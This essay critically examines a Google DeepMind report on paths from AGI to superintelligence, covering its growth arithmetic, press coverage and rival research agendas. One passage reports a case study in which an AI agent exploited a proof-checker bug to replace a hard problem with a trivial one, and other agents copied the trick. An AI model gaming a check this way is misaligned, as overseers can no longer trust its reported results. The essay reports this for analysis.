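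Accepting a claim requires evidence that makes it probable, but whether to pursue it also depends on the cost of the work and the value of an answer. Suppose a $2 million study has a 5% chance of finding a way to avoid a $100 million loss. Its expected benefit is $5 million, so it is worth funding even though it will probably fail. If another $2 million study has a 20% chance of the same benefit, a funder who can afford only one should choose the second.

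High stakes alone can't make a project worthwhile. If no available method could make progress on a question, the chance of success is close to zero however much depends on the answer.

### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time and reinforce one another.

Companies could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. This is the only route with historical data to base a forecast on. Even if individual models stopped improving at human level, companies could run millions of copies.

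Researchers could also discover a fundamentally different way to build AI, perhaps with chips that imitate neurons. Genewein and his co-authors consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

On the third route, many AGI systems would work together in automated companies or markets and achieve more than any one of them could. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

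The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, which could happen in three ways. AI could improve its own code and chips, much as evolution changes genes. It could write proofs, software and other material from which later systems learn, much as people learn from books. AI systems could also specialise and use the resources they save to specialise further. In the report's human example, Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

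The current version lists seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, each with something that might counteract it.

| Friction | What might counteract it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Today's neural networks are not enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
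| Research gets harder | AI that does research |
| AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Large groups of AI systems, or learning directly from the world |
| Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | AI that helps to build and run the tests |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

The June version had six. *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a summary by the Chinese writer AI寒武纪, lists all of them except the difficulty of measurement, which Genewein and colleagues now call the Evaluation Problem. They cite a 2026 case study in which Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick. Others objected, tried to alert the organisers and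 eventually staged a boycott. If AI systems improved themselves by trying to score well on faulty tests, they might only get better at exploiting the faults.

### The theoretical limit

The upper limit in the report is Universal AI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter, one of the authors, described mathematically under the name AIXI. It begins by considering every environment that a computer program could produce. After each observation it gives more weight to the environments that predicted the observation well, and then it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, which is

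score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward.

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

No computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine. They also warn that theoretical limits like this one rarely show what ASI could do in practice. Chess programs, for example, already play far better than people, even though no computer will ever search every possible game. For many problems, the only way to learn how good a shortcut can be is to find it and run it.

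### An assumption, an agenda and a request

Genewein and colleagues assume throughout that people will solve alignment well enough for advanced AI to do what its developers intend. They call this a working assumption that lets them concentrate on technology, and say it is "by no means a given". They also acknowledge that whether it holds could affect the pace of progress, since a company can't make good use of AI researchers it can't control.

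The report ends with about forty research questions under seven headings. They cover data, forecasting, tests for superhuman AI, how groups of agents behave, how AI might improve itself, what theory can establish, and how to keep AI safe.

The report also begins by asking any AI assistant that summarises it to give its definitions, keep its lists intact and say how well its arguments have stood up. Some evidence is already available. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that, at least at one company, AI is speeding up research by more than the growing difficulty of research is slowing it down. The report had treated this as an open question, so the result helps to answer it without proving the report right or wrong.

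The request is a sensible way to keep an old report from misleading people. But an assistant that relies mainly on the report will repeat its judgements, and a reader who asks Gemini is using a product of Google, which published the report.

### Sorting the statements

A reader can separate the report's claims by what would count against them.

| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
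| Measured result | Keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s | A better count of researchers |
| Extrapolation | Effective computing power will continue to grow tenfold a year | A slowdown in the trends behind it |
| Assumption | People solve alignment well enough | AI that its developers can't control |
| Judgement | AI is less likely to stall exactly at human level than to stall earlier or move on fairly smoothly to a weak form of ASI | A long plateau at human level while computing power kept growing |
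| Question | How does the ability of a group grow with the number of agents? | Nothing, though the question may be badly posed or too expensive to answer |

The types often occur together in one passage. The figure of 18 comes from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much more effort it takes to improve chips. Genewein and colleagues extend the result to AI research, which they say is probably getting harder too. They then judge that this will perhaps be only a minor friction, because AI could supply so many researchers. The evidence from chips doesn't support that last judgment.

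### How tenfold growth becomes ten billion

Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would be a ten-billion-fold increase.

| Case | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
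|---|---|---|
| Without rounding | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |
| Rounded | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Half the rounded rate | 5 times | 9.8 million times |
| Investment stays level | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times |

Halving the yearly factor makes the result for the decade about a thousand times smaller. Even the rounding changes it by a factor of three.

Each factor would also have to hold for the whole decade. Investment that grows 2.5 times a year is about 9,500 times as large after ten years. A company that now spends $100 billion a year on computing would then spend about $950 trillion a year, roughly eight times the current annual output of the world economy. Unless the economy itself grew explosively, investment would have to slow down long before then. The report lists a shortage of money among its frictions, but quoting the ten billion figure without mentioning that shortage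 leaves out the main reason to doubt it.

Their estimate that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year has a related problem. The tenfold annual rate behind it includes increased spending, even though the estimate assumes constant cost. They acknowledge this and say the numbers may be a bit lower. Without that increase, the rate is 4.5 times a year, so an 18-fold increase takes about 23 months.

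More computing power doesn't produce a proportional gain in intelligence. The simplest methods that approximate AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily, so ten billion times as much might bring only a modest gain. Better methods could do far more with the same increase, but the size of the increase doesn't show how much more.

### What the headlines made of it

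Genewein and colleagues conclude that the possibility of reaching ASI "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". Someone who gives ASI a 5% chance by 2046 and someone who gives it 80% could both agree with that, so the statement is a good reason to study the possibility but isn't a forecast.

The June summary by Genewein and colleagues was weaker in one respect. They wrote that nobody could rule out continued acceleration "due to large uncertainties", but uncertainty is a poor reason to expect anything in particular, because it leaves a slowdown just as possible. In the current summary, they say only that large uncertainties remain.

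Some of the press was much more definite. 新智元 announced in the headline of *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) that 100 million human-level AIs are an ASI, and added in the article that Google DeepMind had declared AGI out of date. In November, Genewein wrote in *What comes after AGI?* (2026) that the subject was moving from "philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance questions". Koumpouras's Greek article about that essay, *Google Deepmind* (2026), had a headline saying that AI would soon cross a critical threshold. Others were more careful. Liang's headline for *Google DeepMind maps four paths from AGI to ASI* (2026) matched the report, and AI寒武纪 put "continuous explosion" in the headline but explained the bottlenecks in the article.

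The figure of 100 million comes from a thought experiment that 新智元 describes. If companies could afford to run only 1,000 copies of the first AGI, tenfold annual growth would allow 100 million copies after five years, and fivefold growth would allow about three million.

Neither number shows that the copies would amount to an ASI, which has to outperform tens of thousands of well-organised experts on virtually all tasks. A hundred million people of median ability might not be able to do the work of a good physics institute. Unlike such a crowd, AGI systems could share what they learn almost instantly and would already be superhuman at many tasks. Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups of these systems would probably be superhuman at least in the quantity of their work, but they leave open how much more intelligent a group would be than its members.

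### Tests a reader can apply

The report's list of frictions is hard to test, because each one comes with something that might counteract it, so almost any outcome fits. Slow progress could be explained by a strong friction, and fast progress by whatever overcame it. The account of recursive self-improvement allows for an explosion, an early end to progress and anything in between, so no observation could contradict it. The authors seem aware of this, because their agenda includes finding thresholds that would distinguish one scenario from another. Their judgement that AI is unlikely to stall exactly at human level is easier to test, though only after AGI arrives.

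*Which possibilities are missing?* The assumption about alignment excludes futures in which people lose control of AI. The paper also leaves most effects on work, politics and education to others, and describes its map as probably incomplete. A minister who treated the four routes as a full account of what could follow AGI might prepare for rapid scientific progress but not for AI that resists correction.

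Google DeepMind gains when investors, recruits and governments believe AI will become far more powerful. It was already hiring for the subject in April 2025, when a job listing included "AGI to ASI" among its research topics, according to 404 Media's *google deepmind is hiring a post agi research scientist*. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company launched an institute in September 2026 to study what follows AGI, and said that AGI was close. The company had reasons to publish such a report whether or not ASI was near, so its publication is almost no evidence either way.

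Some authors also have an intellectual stake in the agenda. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, developed the theory that the agenda recommends extending, and Alexander Lerchner formulated the idea that AI may be unable to form new concepts. They are among the people best qualified to explain these ideas, but others would be better placed to decide how much funding the ideas should receive. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

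*Do the citations support the claims?* The measurement by Bloom and colleagues directly supports the claim about chip researchers. For the limit on new concepts, the report cites Lerchner's own argument, which shows that someone has made the case but not that it is correct. A few citations are wrong. For example, the report credits "Scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' proposal for systems that explain the world without acting in it, to a 2024 paper by Lu and colleagues. That paper describes nearly the opposite, an AI system that carries out research by itself, and the report cites it for that elsewhere. The error doesn't affect the main argument, but it is a reason to check any reference that a decision depends on.

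*Can anyone answer the questions?* Researchers could start measuring now how a group's performance changes as they add agents, or whether AI can improve its own training data. It is harder to see how anyone could determine what people can anticipate about a fundamental change in AI methods, since the report describes such changes as nearly impossible to predict. The report also expresses hope for laws that would predict the whole course of recursive self-improvement from its first stages, but it says the relevant growth rates are hard to measure early on.

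Some claims can be tested only in a modified form. The authors think it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity. Nobody can run that experiment as they describe it, because it requires as much text as modern models use, and far less survives from that period. Training a model on text from before 1915, when Einstein completed the theory, would be a more practical test, though the shortage of text would still be a handicap.

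### Two rival agendas

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start from the possibility that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. They worry that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, a race to claim resources in space, and the moral status of digital minds. They argue that people can't leave all these decisions to a well-aligned superintelligence, because some would come before it existed.

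Genewein and colleagues set alignment aside to study technology, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse try to show how much could still go wrong if people solved alignment. The two agendas are compatible, but a funder who followed the first would support better tests of AI and studies of groups of AI agents, while one who followed the second would support rules about space or safeguards against a coup.

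Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give priority to institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the timing of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see AI advancing further on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected protection against AI risks.

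METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled is little help in choosing between these agendas, because it covers well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and his co-authors also expect rapid gains. Evidence from open-ended work would be more useful. The case for starting with MacAskill and Moorhouse's list would be stronger if AI began to produce research that experts accepted as original, and companies reorganised around it within months. If laboratories kept reporting large gains but hospitals and ministries took a decade to use them, that would instead support institutional reform.

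A funder doesn't have to choose a single agenda. Measuring how much AI speeds up research would help all three groups, so it is worth funding whichever group is right. Whether to fund work on rules about ownership in space is a harder choice, because the value of those rules depends much more on whether an intelligence explosion happens.

### Moore's law

Forecasts can also change what they describe. In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The industry came to treat his prediction, known as Moore's law, as a schedule. From the 1990s it published roadmaps to tell suppliers what equipment chipmakers would need and by when.

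A shared schedule helps because chipmakers and their suppliers depend on one another. Suppose a chipmaker and an equipment supplier each gain $5 billion if both invest in the next generation of chips, but either loses $3 billion if it invests alone. Each should invest if it thinks the other is more than 37.5% likely to invest. If both put that chance at 30%, neither invests. If a forecast they trust raises it to 60%, each expects to gain 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = $1.8 billion, so both invest and the new chips arrive on time, partly because the companies trusted the forecast.

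Moore's forecast couldn't have helped bring about the chips it predicted if they had been physically impossible. Customers also wanted faster computers, so chips would have improved without the forecast, and nobody can measure how much it added. But the 18-fold increase in researchers shows that the trend didn't continue by itself. People who extrapolated it were also predicting that companies would keep paying more to maintain it.

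Forecasts about AI could have a similar effect. If investors believe that ASI could arrive within twenty years, they may pay for the data centres that make it possible, and governments that fear falling behind may support them. A forecast can also make itself wrong, if warnings about ASI lead to laws that delay it. Sarma and colleagues list this influence of forecasts on events among the limitations of AGI forecasting.

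This makes a track record harder to interpret. A forecaster who gives AGI a 90% chance by 2030 gets an excellent Brier score if it arrives by then, even if it arrived partly because companies acted on the forecast. The score would then reflect the forecaster's influence as well as their insight. A single report probably has little effect on companies that were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars, but many similar reports together could have more.

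### Authority and early questions

Critics can argue that such reports lend authority to speculation. *From AGI to ASI* has fourteen authors, a famous company's name and hundreds of references, and it places theorems about AIXI near guesses about the next two decades. Readers may trust the guesses more because of the theorems. Even asking how to steer groups of AGI systems can mislead, because it suggests that such groups are coming. After enough reports and headlines, officials may come to expect ASI even though nobody has produced new evidence for it.

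The reply is that someone has to ask the questions before the answers are urgently needed. Tests for superhuman AI don't exist yet and could take years to develop, and METR's assessment of Anthropic came out more than a year after the acceleration began. If careful researchers avoided the subject, the public would hear about it from less careful people. Genewein and colleagues also state their uncertainty repeatedly and say they have low confidence in one central judgement.

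An early report helped climate science by giving a range that later researchers could test. In 1979 a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, though the world had not yet warmed enough for anyone to check this directly. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C. Charney's group had well-established physics to work from, which nobody has for ASI, so a range for the arrival of ASI would have to be much wider and would deserve less trust.

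The reply is a good defence of the research questions, most of which are worth studying even if ASI is unlikely, but a weaker defence of the claim that ASI within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". If the claim had included even a rough probability range, such as 5% to 50%, readers could have seen how far it was from a prediction that ASI would arrive soon, and later evidence could have counted against it.
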